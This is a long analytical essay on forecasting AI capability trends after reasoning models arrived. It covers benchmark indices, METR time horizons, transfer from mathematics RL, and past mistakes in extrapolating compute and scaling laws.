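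The difficulty of checking answers can't fully explain where reasoning models improve. A program can easily score a GeoBench answer by comparing two locations, yet something holds reasoning models back there. Epoch AI suggests it may be weak image handling, but reasoning models did improve on VPCT, another visual test. They also did well on AidanBench, which asks for creative, open-ended answers. Several beat GPT-4.5, which had a reputation for good writing and probably used more training compute.

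The 10% figure is also weak evidence of how much real work does not benefit from reasoning training, because benchmark designers prefer questions with clear answers, and reasoning models do best on those.

### Time horizons outside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons from public scores on nine existing benchmarks, and treated Tesla's self-driving data separately:

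| Domain | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests and software | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through web pages or the screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla self-driving | Different method | About 20 months |

For benchmarks with only an overall score, METR had to assume that success falls with task length as steeply as it does on METR's own tasks, so the individual values are rough.

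Computer use lagged but improved at a similar pace. A horizon 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings behind, or about two years if the horizon doubles every four months. Difficulty in checking doesn't explain the lag, since these benchmarks also have automatic scoring. The paper introducing OSWorld, one of the two computer-use tests, attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Self-driving improved much more slowly, so no single doubling time fits every domain.

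None of these results measures work that needs human judgement. METR notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that the benchmarks mostly leave out. It also expects benchmarks to be easier than real tasks in the same field, because tasks that are easy to score are easy to improve on through RL. METR still says on its tracker that horizons across all economically valuable tasks will probably range over several orders of magnitude.

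### What experienced workers think of the answers

The broadest evidence on ordinary work comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026). They selected more than 6,000 tasks from the US government's catalogue of occupational tasks, keeping those that are at least partly text-based and for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save 10% of the time needed. They then built about 12,000 specific examples from these tasks, and five of 41 models attempted each example.

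People experienced in the work then rated the answers from 1 to 9. A 7 meant a manager would accept the answer without edits, an 8 meant it matched an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better than an average worker's. Across all models, 60% of answers reached 7 or more, 50% reached 8 or more, and 27% reached 9.

On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, leading models met the minimum standard roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% of the time in the third quarter of 2025. Newer models improved about as much on long tasks as on short ones, and by broadly similar amounts in most kinds of job. Within the same generation, larger models outperformed smaller ones mainly on short tasks. Progress since 2024 has therefore reached well beyond mathematics and code, though a comparison by release date can't show how much of it came from reasoning training.

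Mertens and colleagues also report that the length of task models can do doubled every 2.7 months, which looks as fast as METR's recent trend for software. The similarity is misleading, because success in their data hardly depends on task length:

log-odds of success = a − 0.27 × log₁₀(human time)

An increase in the success rate from 60% to 70% adds 0.44 to the log-odds. Each tenfold increase in task length lowers the log-odds by 0.27. Dividing 0.44 by 0.27 gives 1.64 factors of ten, so the models can do tasks 43 times as long with the same success rate. Over 15 months, that is one doubling of task length every 2.8 months.

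When Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data, the coefficient was 1.08, which makes the curve four times as steep. At that slope, the same improvement in success rate from 60% to 70% would correspond to tasks only 2.6 times as long, and the doubling time would be 11 months. They prefer to measure progress by success rates because, when the curve is nearly flat, a small improvement in success rate corresponds to a huge change in task length.

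Success rates suggest slower progress than on standard benchmarks. The gain of 0.44 in log-odds over 15 months is about 0.35 a year. Over a similar period, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found gains of 1.1 to 2.6 a year on tests of science, mathematics and software. The comparison is rough, because the two studies selected models differently and inconsistent human ratings make any improvement look smaller. But the benchmark gains are three to seven times as large, and noise alone is unlikely to explain that difference.

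The study can't show whether reasoning models changed the pace of improvement, because its trend begins in the second quarter of 2024, after the suspected break began. It also gave the models all the information they needed and asked for answers of no more than 700 words. Performance on real tasks that involve finding information, editing files or talking to colleagues may have improved at a different rate.

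### Does practice in mathematics carry over?

If RL on mathematics made models better at everything, the shortage of other checkable tasks would matter much less. Cheng and colleagues tested this with the Qwen3-14B model from their scaling experiment and with Google's Gemma 3 12B, which they trained on the same mathematics problems. They compared scores before and after RL on 18 benchmarks, including these:

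| Benchmark | Subject | Qwen3-14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Mathematics | 14.3% → 33.1% | 25.9% → 28.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.4% → 35.3% | 30.5% → 30.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 42.4% → 47.3% | 38.1% → 35.9% |
| ACPBench | Planning | 54.3% → 66.1% | 69.3% → 65.0% |
| ToolUse | Calling software tools | 30.9% → 22.7% | 43.3% → 52.6% |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 66.2% → 59.6% | 69.3% → 68.1% |
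| CoQA | Questions about a text | 11.8% → 53.6% | 52.3% → 78.6% |

Outside mathematics, Qwen improved on eight of the 14 benchmarks and Gemma on only four. On eight of the 14, one model improved while the other got worse. The effect of mathematics training on another subject therefore depends on both the subject and the starting model, and a forecaster can't predict it from the mathematics scores.

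A model can get better at mathematics while getting worse at a simpler task. For example, one ToolUse question asked Qwen for five facts about axolotls, with sources. Before RL, the model made the one correct request to the search tool and stopped. After RL, it failed because it made the same request, then made up the rest of the exchange and repeated the request.

Cheng and colleagues explain such results with the idea behind their scaling curves, which is that RL shifts a model towards strategies that worked in training. This shift carries over to new tasks, so the model scores higher on tasks that need those strategies but loses the ability to do some tasks that need strategies training made less likely. In a sample of 240 mathematics, science and programming questions, Qwen used an average of 3.2 different strategies per question before RL and 2.7 afterwards.

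Developers can limit the damage by mixing in other tasks, as DeepSeek did in R1's second round of RL, but each addition has side effects. The copy of Qwen that was also trained on coding scored 30% instead of 24% on programming contests, but 57% instead of 60% on following instructions. All 18 benchmarks are scored automatically, so the experiment measures transfer between subjects but doesn't show how much mathematics training helps with writing or professional judgement.

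### What uneven progress does to a single score

The ECI assumes that each model has one ability, C, which determines its expected score on every benchmark. A model with two abilities might look like this:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(wV + (1 − w)U − D)))

V is ability on checkable tasks such as mathematics and code, and U is ability on everything else. The weight w, between 0 and 1, measures how much the benchmark depends on V. As before, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. If V and U are always equal, the formula reduces to the one-ability version.

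Suppose that each benchmark depends entirely on V or entirely on U, and that all have the same slope and known difficulties. The single number that best fits the log-odds of a model's scores is then

C = s × V + (1 − s) × U

where s is the share of benchmarks that depend on V. Now let both abilities grow by 6 points a year until reasoning models arrive. After that, V grows by 18 points a year and U continues at 6:

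| Share of mathematics and code benchmarks | Index growth before | Index growth after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| One third | 6 | 10 |
| Two thirds | 6 | 14 |
| All | 6 | 18 |

In this example, the index's speedup is proportional to the weight it gives mathematics and code (V), even though the other abilities (U) improve at the same rate as before. With a weight of two thirds, the example matches the slopes Epoch AI measured, which were 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. The example matches because V's growth was set to 18 points a year, so the match isn't evidence that U's growth really stayed at 6.

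A two-thirds share is realistic, though. In Epoch AI's statistical analysis of the data behind the index, 12 benchmarks made up 80% of the weight in the main dimension, and eight of those 12 test mathematics or programming.

Steep benchmarks also count for more than shallow ones, because this kind of fit weights each benchmark by the square of its slope. If half the benchmarks test mathematics and code and their slopes are 1.5 times as steep as the rest, they get 69% of the weight. The index would then grow by 14.3 points a year instead of 12.

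### How many abilities do the scores contain?

Studies from the pretraining era found different numbers of factors underlying benchmark scores. Ilić and Gignac (2024), cited in Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found one general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation. Another early analysis found three factors, labelled reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

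Epoch AI's analysis found one large dimension that accounted for about half the variation in newer data, and a second that was barely distinguishable from noise. The second dimension separated models good at using software tools from models good at vision and very hard mathematics. Anthropic's models had the five highest scores on it, which is why the analysis has "Claudiness" in its title.

In a separate comparison of benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same category and 0.68 between tests in different categories. It cautions that comparing models released years apart inflates such correlations, because the newer model is better at almost everything.

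High correlations can't rule out the uneven growth in the example above. If every new model is better at both V and U, the models rank in the same order on both, even if V grows three times as fast as U. Abilities that share one dominant dimension improve together but can still improve at different speeds.

Krakauer examined whether the number of dimensions changed over time, using four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and code. The main dimension accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% from April to September 2024, and 64% after reasoning models arrived. This decline is consistent with a split between reasoning and other abilities, but the last figure comes from only four models, and Krakauer says that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor. Four models can differ along at most three independent dimensions, so even with random scores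 the largest would account for at least a third of the variation, and usually far more. Models were also scoring close to the maximum on several of the tests by then, which weakens correlations.

Analysts outside Epoch AI have since fitted a version of the index with four abilities, which they interpret as abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge, work with software tools and older question-answering. This version predicted missing scores better than a version with one ability. However, only 6% of test-taker and benchmark pairs had a score, and repeated runs found the same four abilities only after the analysts added assumptions. The analysts also included human test-takers, whose strengths differ greatly from those of AI models, so some of the extra abilities may reflect that difference.

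The reason for the common dimension matters more to a forecaster than the exact number of dimensions. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, so progress in mathematics also improves performance on other tasks. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark data would look much the same in either world. Epoch AI takes the Claude dimension as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding with tools didn't also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The mixed transfer results of Cheng and colleagues also support the contingent explanation.

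If progress on hard-to-check tasks depends on developers continuing to fund suitable training in each area, a trend fitted to mathematics and code can't predict that progress.

### A scale without natural units

The essay that compared the ECI with IQ raises the more basic objection that no scale of AI capability has natural units. Test scores can rank models, but to say that progress has accelerated, a forecaster must also compare the sizes of the gaps between models, and those sizes depend on the scale.

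Claude Opus 4.5 has a corrected time horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 has one of 719. The increase is larger than all earlier progress when measured in minutes, but it is only 1.3 doublings, a small part of the total number of doublings. The data can't show which unit better measures capability.

The ECI's units come from its formula, which assumes that scores on all benchmarks follow the same S-curve, differing only in position and slope. If some benchmarks follow a different curve, the gaps between models change but their order stays roughly the same.

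According to the essay, changes in the tests caused the bends in the trends for both the ECI and METR's time horizons. Many new benchmarks came out from 2024 on, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and their slopes are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks. As these tests gained influence, the ECI may have shifted towards what reasoning models do best, which would make their general progress look faster than it was.

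METR's suite has a similar divide between easy and hard tests. The shortest quarter of its tasks are mostly single software actions, while most of the others need many steps. The faster trend begins roughly when the leading models pass a score of 25%, after which further gains come mainly from the longer tasks. If a task has 20 steps and the model must get every one right, raising its success rate per step from 90% to 95% lifts its success rate on the whole task from 12% to 36%. Steady improvement on single steps would therefore look like a sudden acceleration on long tasks.

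The evidence for this explanation is mostly that it is consistent with the results. It can explain why WeirdML, a single benchmark with a shallow slope, showed no break, but Epoch AI's explanation about a lack of targeted RL accounts for that just as well. A better test would refit the ECI using only benchmarks from before 2024, or only benchmarks with similar slopes. In a later discussion, the essay's author expected the acceleration to remain with a different choice of curve and to weaken only mildly with older benchmarks. The shared artefact therefore casts more doubt on the size of the acceleration than on its existence.

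One reply to the objection, which the author considers reasonable, is that the most important abilities may depend more on reasoning at higher levels. A junior programmer can often manage with remembered examples, while designing a large system takes a long series of correct decisions. If so, tests that shift towards reasoning still measure what matters, and a faster rise on them is real progress.

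This reply is strongest for software and research, where METR found that success falls steeply as tasks get longer. It is weaker for the office work that Mertens and colleagues studied, where length mattered much less. Needing a long chain of correct steps seems to be less of an obstacle in that work, so better multi-step reasoning should bring smaller gains. A forecast of automated AI research can reasonably give mathematics and code a large weight, but one of office work should start from the slower trend in answers that workers would accept.

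## How badly did earlier changes of regime mislead extrapolations?

Earlier extrapolations were off by factors ranging from about three to more than a thousand, and researchers took roughly two to four years to publish corrected fits. The worst errors came from extending a growth rate over time. Mistakes about how to allocate a fixed amount of compute had much smaller effects.

### The compute trend of 2018

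OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Its main chart ran from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier trained with 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program of October 2017 trained with about 300,000 times as much. A petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, so training AlphaGo Zero took about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

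Five more years of doubling every 3.4 months would have multiplied compute by 2^(60/3.4), or about 205,000, giving a training run of 3.1 × 10^28 FLOP in October 2022. GPT-4, the nearest real comparison, was released five months later and took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, so the extrapolation was about 1,500 times too high.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, re-fitted the history with 123 notable systems going back to 1952. Compute doubled every 21.3 months until 2010, then every 5.7 months for models of ordinary size. From late 2015 they also saw a separate group of very large models, starting with AlphaGo, whose compute doubled every 9.9 months. The table applies several growth rates to AlphaGo Zero's compute:

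| Doubling time | Growth in five years | Forecast for October 2022 (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months (OpenAI) | 205,000-fold | 3.1 × 10^28 | 1,500 times too high |
| 5.7 months (ordinary models) | 1,500-fold | 2.2 × 10^26 | 11 times too high |
| 9.9 months (very large models) | 67-fold | 1.0 × 10^25 | Half the actual figure |
| 24 months | 6-fold | 8.5 × 10^23 | 25 times too low |

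The comparison unfairly favors the 9.9-month rate, because Sevilla and colleagues fitted it to models released up to early 2022. The last row is close to what a forecaster might have chosen after seeing the old trend fail. Lyzhov argued in 2021 that growth had stalled, since GPT-3 had needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, and put the doubling time at more than two years.

Sevilla and colleagues think OpenAI's rate was too fast because its line joined two groups of models, ordinary ones at the start and very large ones at the end. The very large models' compute started two to three orders of magnitude above the older trend, so the slope included a one-time jump in what companies were willing to spend. A single line through non-reasoning and reasoning models can produce the same error.

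The evidence for this explanation is only moderate. Leaving out the very large models lengthens the 2012–2017 doubling time from 3.7 to 4.5 months, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. A single trend that slowed after 2017 would also fit the data. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large models by eye and say they aren't confident in the distinction.

Checking the cost would have exposed the problem much sooner than new data did. OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the largest runs of 2018 cost single-digit millions of dollars. If a run used $5 million of hardware, 205,000 times as much would cost about $1 trillion, OpenAI's figure for the world's annual hardware budget. Cheaper chips would have reduced the bill, but not by enough. OpenAI acknowledged that cost would eventually limit the trend, but warned against confidence that it would stop in the short term. Carey (2018) pointed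 out within two months of OpenAI's post that such growth would quickly become unaffordable, while the re-fit by Sevilla and colleagues came almost four years after the post.

The break around 2010 would have misled forecasters in the other direction. Extending the older 21.3-month doubling time to 2022 gives about 100-fold growth, while a 5.7-month doubling time gives about 40-million-fold growth. OpenAI's original chart couldn't show this break because it started in 2012, and OpenAI added the earlier systems only in 2019.

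### How large should a model be?

Forecasters also made mistakes about how developers should use their compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted power laws to the loss of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, then worked out the best model size for each budget:

N = 1.3 × 10^9 × (C_min)^0.73

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" defines C_min as the least compute, in petaflop/s-days, needed to reach a given loss. Training at the paper's recommended batch size takes twice as much compute. Under the paper's scaling law, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text.

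Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that size and text should grow about equally, each with roughly the square root of compute. Their main example was Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and a training budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP. The older law gives this recommendation for the same budget:

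- 5.76 × 10^23 / 8.64 × 10^19 = 6,667 petaflop/s-days
- C_min = 6,667 / 2 = 3,333
- N = 1.3 × 10^9 × 3,333^0.73 = 485 billion parameters
- D = 5.76 × 10^23 / (6 × 485 × 10^9) = 198 billion tokens

Hoffmann and colleagues recommended 67 billion parameters and about 1.5 trillion tokens. The disagreement is much smaller at lower budgets:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Size under Kaplan's law | Size under Chinchilla | Ratio |
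|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^20 | 1.0 billion | 1.0 billion | 1.0 |
| 1.0 × 10^21 | 4.7 billion | 2.9 billion | 1.6 |
| 5.76 × 10^23 | 485 billion | 67 billion | 7.2 |

The laws agree at about a billion parameters, close to the size of the largest models that Kaplan and colleagues trained. They disagree widely only beyond the range of those models.

The main flaw in Kaplan and colleagues' analysis involved the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. Developers usually lower it gradually until the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model, so a loss recorded partway through, while the learning rate was still high, was worse than a run planned to end at that point would have reached. Hoffmann and colleagues say this made training on smaller amounts of text look less effective than it was, and contributed to the advice to put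 most extra compute into model size. They also found that the best achievable loss doesn't follow an exactly straight line on a log scale, so the recommended split depends on whether the fit uses small models or large ones.

A close fit couldn't have revealed the schedule problem because every data point shared it. A close fit shows only that a curve matches runs trained in one particular way, so it isn't evidence of what would happen if developers trained differently.

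Kaplan and colleagues warned that their laws would eventually contradict each other. They expected the laws to break down at or before roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of about ten. But Hoffmann and colleagues found an error in the laws at only 12 petaflop/s-days (10^21 FLOP), where a model with 2.8 billion parameters reached a lower loss than one with 4.7 billion.

The larger test was Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens with about the same compute as Gopher. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. Human forecasters had expected the best score to reach only 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla's result. The comparison with Gopher isn't perfectly controlled, because Chinchilla also used a better optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the model during training. The correction took 26 months, during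 which developers trained several very large models on only about 300 billion tokens each.

### An error in the correction

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best model size in three ways. Two gave about 20 tokens per parameter, but the third, which fitted the Chinchilla loss formula, implied about 70. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) investigated this discrepancy in *Chinchilla Scaling* by recovering 240 data points from the colours and positions of dots in a published chart.

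They found that the fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up. Rounding made things worse. Changing β, the exponent on the number of training tokens, from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises the part of the loss that depends on data by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The published uncertainty was also implausibly small, and would have required about 600,000 training runs instead of a few hundred. Their corrected formula is

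L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

The corrected fit supports about 20 tokens per parameter, which matches Chinchilla's design. The main advice from 2022 therefore still held, but the faulty constants went uncorrected for two years, and other researchers used them in their work.

Under the corrected formula, the model that Kaplan's law recommends for Gopher's budget has a predicted loss of 2.01, compared with 1.97 for Hoffmann's recommendation. Kaplan's law therefore uses about 3.4 times as much compute as the better split would need to reach 2.01, a smaller error than its sevenfold overestimate of model size. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that switching laws improved compute efficiency by between 1.75-fold for models the size of GPT-2 and 4-fold for much larger ones.

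The true penalty for following Kaplan's recommendation could be higher. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, whose losses were far above the formula's predictions. Kaplan's recommendation for Gopher's budget is 0.41 tokens per parameter, just above that range.

The Chinchilla formula can also mislead outside the range it was fitted to. *Skaling* (2026) tested it on several collections of training runs. In two of them, it accounted for more than 99% of the variation, but its errors on the farthest extrapolations were three and six times as large as its errors inside the fitted range.

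### Small models, long training

Developers later moved away from the Chinchilla ratio on purpose. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter to make them cheap to run. The ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but that budget does not include the cost of running the model afterwards.

The corrected loss formula can estimate this trade-off. All three models below have the same predicted loss:

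| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute | Compute per token of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67 billion | 1.4 trillion | 21 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 30 billion | 4.8 trillion | 160 | 1.5 | 0.45 |
| 20 billion | 15 trillion | 770 | 3.2 | 0.30 |

The last two columns are relative to the largest model. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it generates, so the 30-billion-parameter model recovers its extra training compute after about 3.9 trillion tokens of output. If long chains of thought make each answer 20 times as long, the model reaches that total after a twentieth as many answers.

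After this change, outsiders could no longer reliably estimate training compute from model size alone. Under the 20-to-1 rule, they could calculate it as 6 × N × 20N, where N is the number of parameters. For the 30-billion-parameter model, this formula gives 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which is too low by a factor of 8. For the 20-billion-parameter model, the estimate is too low by a factor of 38.

These figures only illustrate the possible error, because the formula may be less accurate so far from the usual ratio. Kaplan and colleagues had already noted in 2020 that smaller models save money on inference, and nobody had to discover a faulty fit in this case. The loss formula can still apply, but a forecaster needs to know both the model's size and the amount of training text.

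### What changed, and what stayed measurable

The compute trend changed slope, but that trend measures how much compute was used over time, not what compute could achieve. Chinchilla changed the slope of recommended model size against compute, cutting the exponent from 0.73 to about 0.50. It also improved performance for a given compute budget, by an amount that grows with scale, as with the scale-dependent algorithms that Gundlach and colleagues studied. Overtraining changed the inputs, because total compute no longer determined model size, even approximately.

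Researchers counted training compute in FLOP both before and after 2018, and they judged both allocation laws by the same outcome, how well models predicted text. Hoffmann and colleagues could therefore compare the laws directly by training two models with the same budget and checking which had the lower loss.

With the move to reasoning models, forecasters had to switch from loss to test scores just as RL and inference compute began to matter. An apparent change of slope, such as the one in the ECI, can therefore come from the models, the added RL and inference compute, or the tests.

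Pairs such as DeepSeek-V3 and R1 are the closest equivalent to Hoffmann's experiment, but outsiders have too few of them to measure a new slope.

### Can a formula allow for breaks?

Caballero and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a general formula for curves that change slope:

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) × ∏ᵢ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢfᵢ)

Here x is an input such as compute, y is the performance measure, and a is the level that y approaches when the curve keeps falling. The product has one factor for each break, in which dᵢ sets where the break occurs, cᵢ sets how much the slope changes, and fᵢ sets how gradual the change is. When a is subtracted from y and both axes are logarithmic, the slope is −c₀ before the first break and −(c₀ + c₁) after it. A curve with n breaks has n + 1 nearly straight segments.

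With enough segments, this formula can fit any smooth curve, so a good fit to past data is weak evidence. Caballero and colleagues report that it also extrapolates accurately and usually needs few segments. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) also describes the formula's predictions as reasonably good, but describes such extrapolations as inherently uncertain.

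The formula can't predict a sharp break that hasn't begun to affect the data. Suppose c₁ is 0.1, f₁ is 0.5, and the largest model has a tenth of the compute at which the break occurs. The factor that the break adds to the formula is then (1 + 0.1²)^(−0.05), or 0.9995. This changes a loss of 3 by at most 0.0015, far less than the differences of about 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found between training runs that differed only in their random starting point. A curve with no break, or with a break of a different size somewhere else, would fit the data equally well. A gradual break affects the data earlier, but the first few points it affects give little information about the final slope.

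Some simpler formulas cannot represent an acceleration. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits loss with a sum of two power laws, L = a + b·C^(−c) + e·C^(−f). If b and e are positive, the decline in reducible loss (L − a) can only slow on a log-log plot as compute increases.

Caballero's formula allows acceleration, but it has only one input. Treating R1's gain over V3 as a break at a particular amount of compute would imply that any model trained with more compute than that improves in the same way, whether or not it had reasoning training.

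## Is the faster pace lasting, or a one-off catch-up?

RL compute could grow very quickly after o1 because it started from almost nothing. That can happen only once, so several forecasters expected progress to slow in late 2025, 2026 or 2027. The ECI showed no clear slowdown by September 2026, so either RL was still catching up or another source of progress had replaced it.

### Growth from a small base

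Suppose a developer spends r times as much compute on RL as on pretraining. Multiplying RL by ten then multiplies total training compute by

(1 + 10r) / (1 + r)

| RL compute relative to pretraining | Effect of ten times the RL on total training compute |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times |
| 3.75% | 1.33 times |
| 20% | 2.5 times |
| 100% | 5.5 times |

The two middle rows are published estimates for DeepSeek's first reasoning models, the lower for R1-Zero and the higher for R1. At 1%, a tenfold increase in RL compute adds only 9% to total compute. When RL and pretraining compute are equal, the same increase raises the total 5.5 times if pretraining stays fixed. With total compute growing fourfold a year, that takes about 15 months, or 20 months if pretraining grows in step with RL.

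### The forecasts

Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* applied this argument in May 2025. OpenAI had increased RL compute tenfold from o1 to o3 in only four months. If developers kept up that pace, RL compute would reach the scale of the largest training runs "perhaps within a year". After that, RL compute could grow only as fast as total training compute, so progress in reasoning models might slow.

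The date depends on how much RL developers were already using, and Epoch AI had only a few rough estimates:

| Model | RL compute (FLOP) | Relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 6 × 10^23 | About 20% |
| Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra | About 10^23 | Under 1% |
| Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning | Under 10^20 | Under 0.01% |

The Nvidia and Microsoft models had first learned from reasoning written by other models, so they are a poor guide to what o1 or o3 needed. R1 is a better guide, and its RL cost about $1 million. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in January 2025 that companies were trying to raise RL spending to "hundreds of millions and billions".

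The largest training runs at the time used more than 10^26 FLOP, at least 170 times as much as R1's RL. If RL compute grew tenfold every three to five months while the largest runs grew fourfold a year, RL would close that gap in 8 to 15 months, between September 2025 and April 2026. But the assumed growth rate for RL comes from a single pair of models. If RL compute grew only tenfold a year, it would take more than five years to close the gap.

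Epoch AI also gave reasons the forecast could be wrong. Developers might run out of suitable practice problems, which would slow progress sooner. Or better data and algorithms might have produced most of the gains so far, in which case progress could stay fast even after growth in RL compute slowed.

In early 2026, a forecaster on an online forum made a similar prediction for METR's time horizons. Horizons had been doubling about every three and a half months, and the forecaster expected the doubling time to return to seven months in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizable share of compute spending. Two years at the faster pace would still leave horizons about ten times as long as under the older trend, a lead of roughly two years. One reader thought the slowdown had already begun after o3 if horizons are measured at 80% success, but failures on very short tasks distort that measure.

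### What the scores did

The record scores in Epoch AI's table, with GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 added, rose at a very uneven pace:

| Period | Record-setting models | Points gained | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to April 2025 | o1-mini to o3 | 10.4 | 18 |
| April to October 2025 | o3 to GPT-5 Pro | 3.2 | 7 |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro | 11.4 | 21 |
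| April to September 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro to GPT-6 Astra | 4.3 | 12 |

Progress averaged 15 points a year over the whole period. The six months before October 2025 looked just like the predicted slowdown, but the next six were the fastest of all. Most of these scores have a 90% range of three to six points, so a few months of slow or fast progress mean very little.

Reasoning models improved by about 14 points a year and ordinary ones by 6. If growth in RL compute explained the whole 8-point difference, and that compute grew tenfold every four months, each tenfold increase added about 2.7 points. Fourfold growth a year would then add only 1.6 points. By this rough calculation, the slowdown to look for if RL growth fell to that rate is from about 14 points a year to about 7.6.

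If that change had come in December 2025, when GPT-5.2 Pro held the record at 155.1, the record should have reached about 160.6 by early September. Astra scored more than five points higher. If the change came in late April 2026, the predicted record is 164.5, which is too close to Astra's score to reject. The index is therefore evidence against an early end to the catch-up, but the catch-up could still have ended in the spring of 2026.

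The prediction about METR's horizons is harder to check, because the leading models reached the limit of the task suite just when the slowdown was predicted. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues described capabilities relevant to AI research as still improving rapidly but getting harder to measure.

Outsiders don't know what share of training compute goes to RL. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that in 2026 METR saw Anthropic's figures for training compute in each domain, but that Anthropic redacted the details. Cost at least gives outsiders an upper limit on RL compute. If the cost of RL had grown tenfold every four months from R1's $1 million in January 2025, it would have reached $1 billion in January 2026 and $100 billion that September. No developer could plausibly have spent that much on one model, so RL compute must have been growing more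 slowly than that by the summer of 2026, or must never have kept up the pace from o1 to o3.

### What could have kept the pace up

Better RL methods are the simplest explanation. They can raise the ceiling on scores, so successive models can keep improving with little extra RL compute. But outsiders can't measure how much the better methods contributed.

Pretraining also kept improving. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's pretraining loss curve in December 2026, a month after OpenAI published its own. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows the two curves together, and loss falls over time in both. These gains came before any RL, through more compute, better data or better methods.

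A return to larger training runs could explain much of the recent progress. The essay *Over eight months of progress in two* speculates that Anthropic trained Claude Mythos Preview with around 10^27 FLOP, about 15 times the central estimate for GPT-5. Under the pretraining-era relationship, 15 times the compute would add about 11 index points, and the record rose by 12.5 points between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The compute figure is a guess based on Anthropic's overall supply of chips, and the old relationship fits reasoning models poorly, so the match may be a coincidence. If it isn't, part of the recent progress was another catch-up, this time by companies returning to the long-run trend in training compute. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the same relationship predicts a gain of only five or six points a year.

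AI companies also have more money for larger runs. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, estimates that leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. If developers put that money into training, RL compute could grow faster than fourfold a year even after it catches up with pretraining.

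More inference also contributed to the gains in Epoch AI's table. OpenAI's Pro models, which use more compute for each answer, hold several recent records. The Pro version scored 0.3 points above the standard model for GPT-5, 1.8 for GPT-5.2, 2.1 for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for GPT-5.5. The record rose by 11.7 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, but about a quarter of that gain disappears if the comparison ends with the standard GPT-5.5. OpenAI's standard models still gained about 12 points a year, twice the pace of the older non-reasoning trend.

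### AI systems that help with AI research

The best evidence for the remaining cause, AI that speeds up AI research, comes from a single company. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The baseline period includes the first year of reasoning models, so this speed-up would be in addition to the earlier one.

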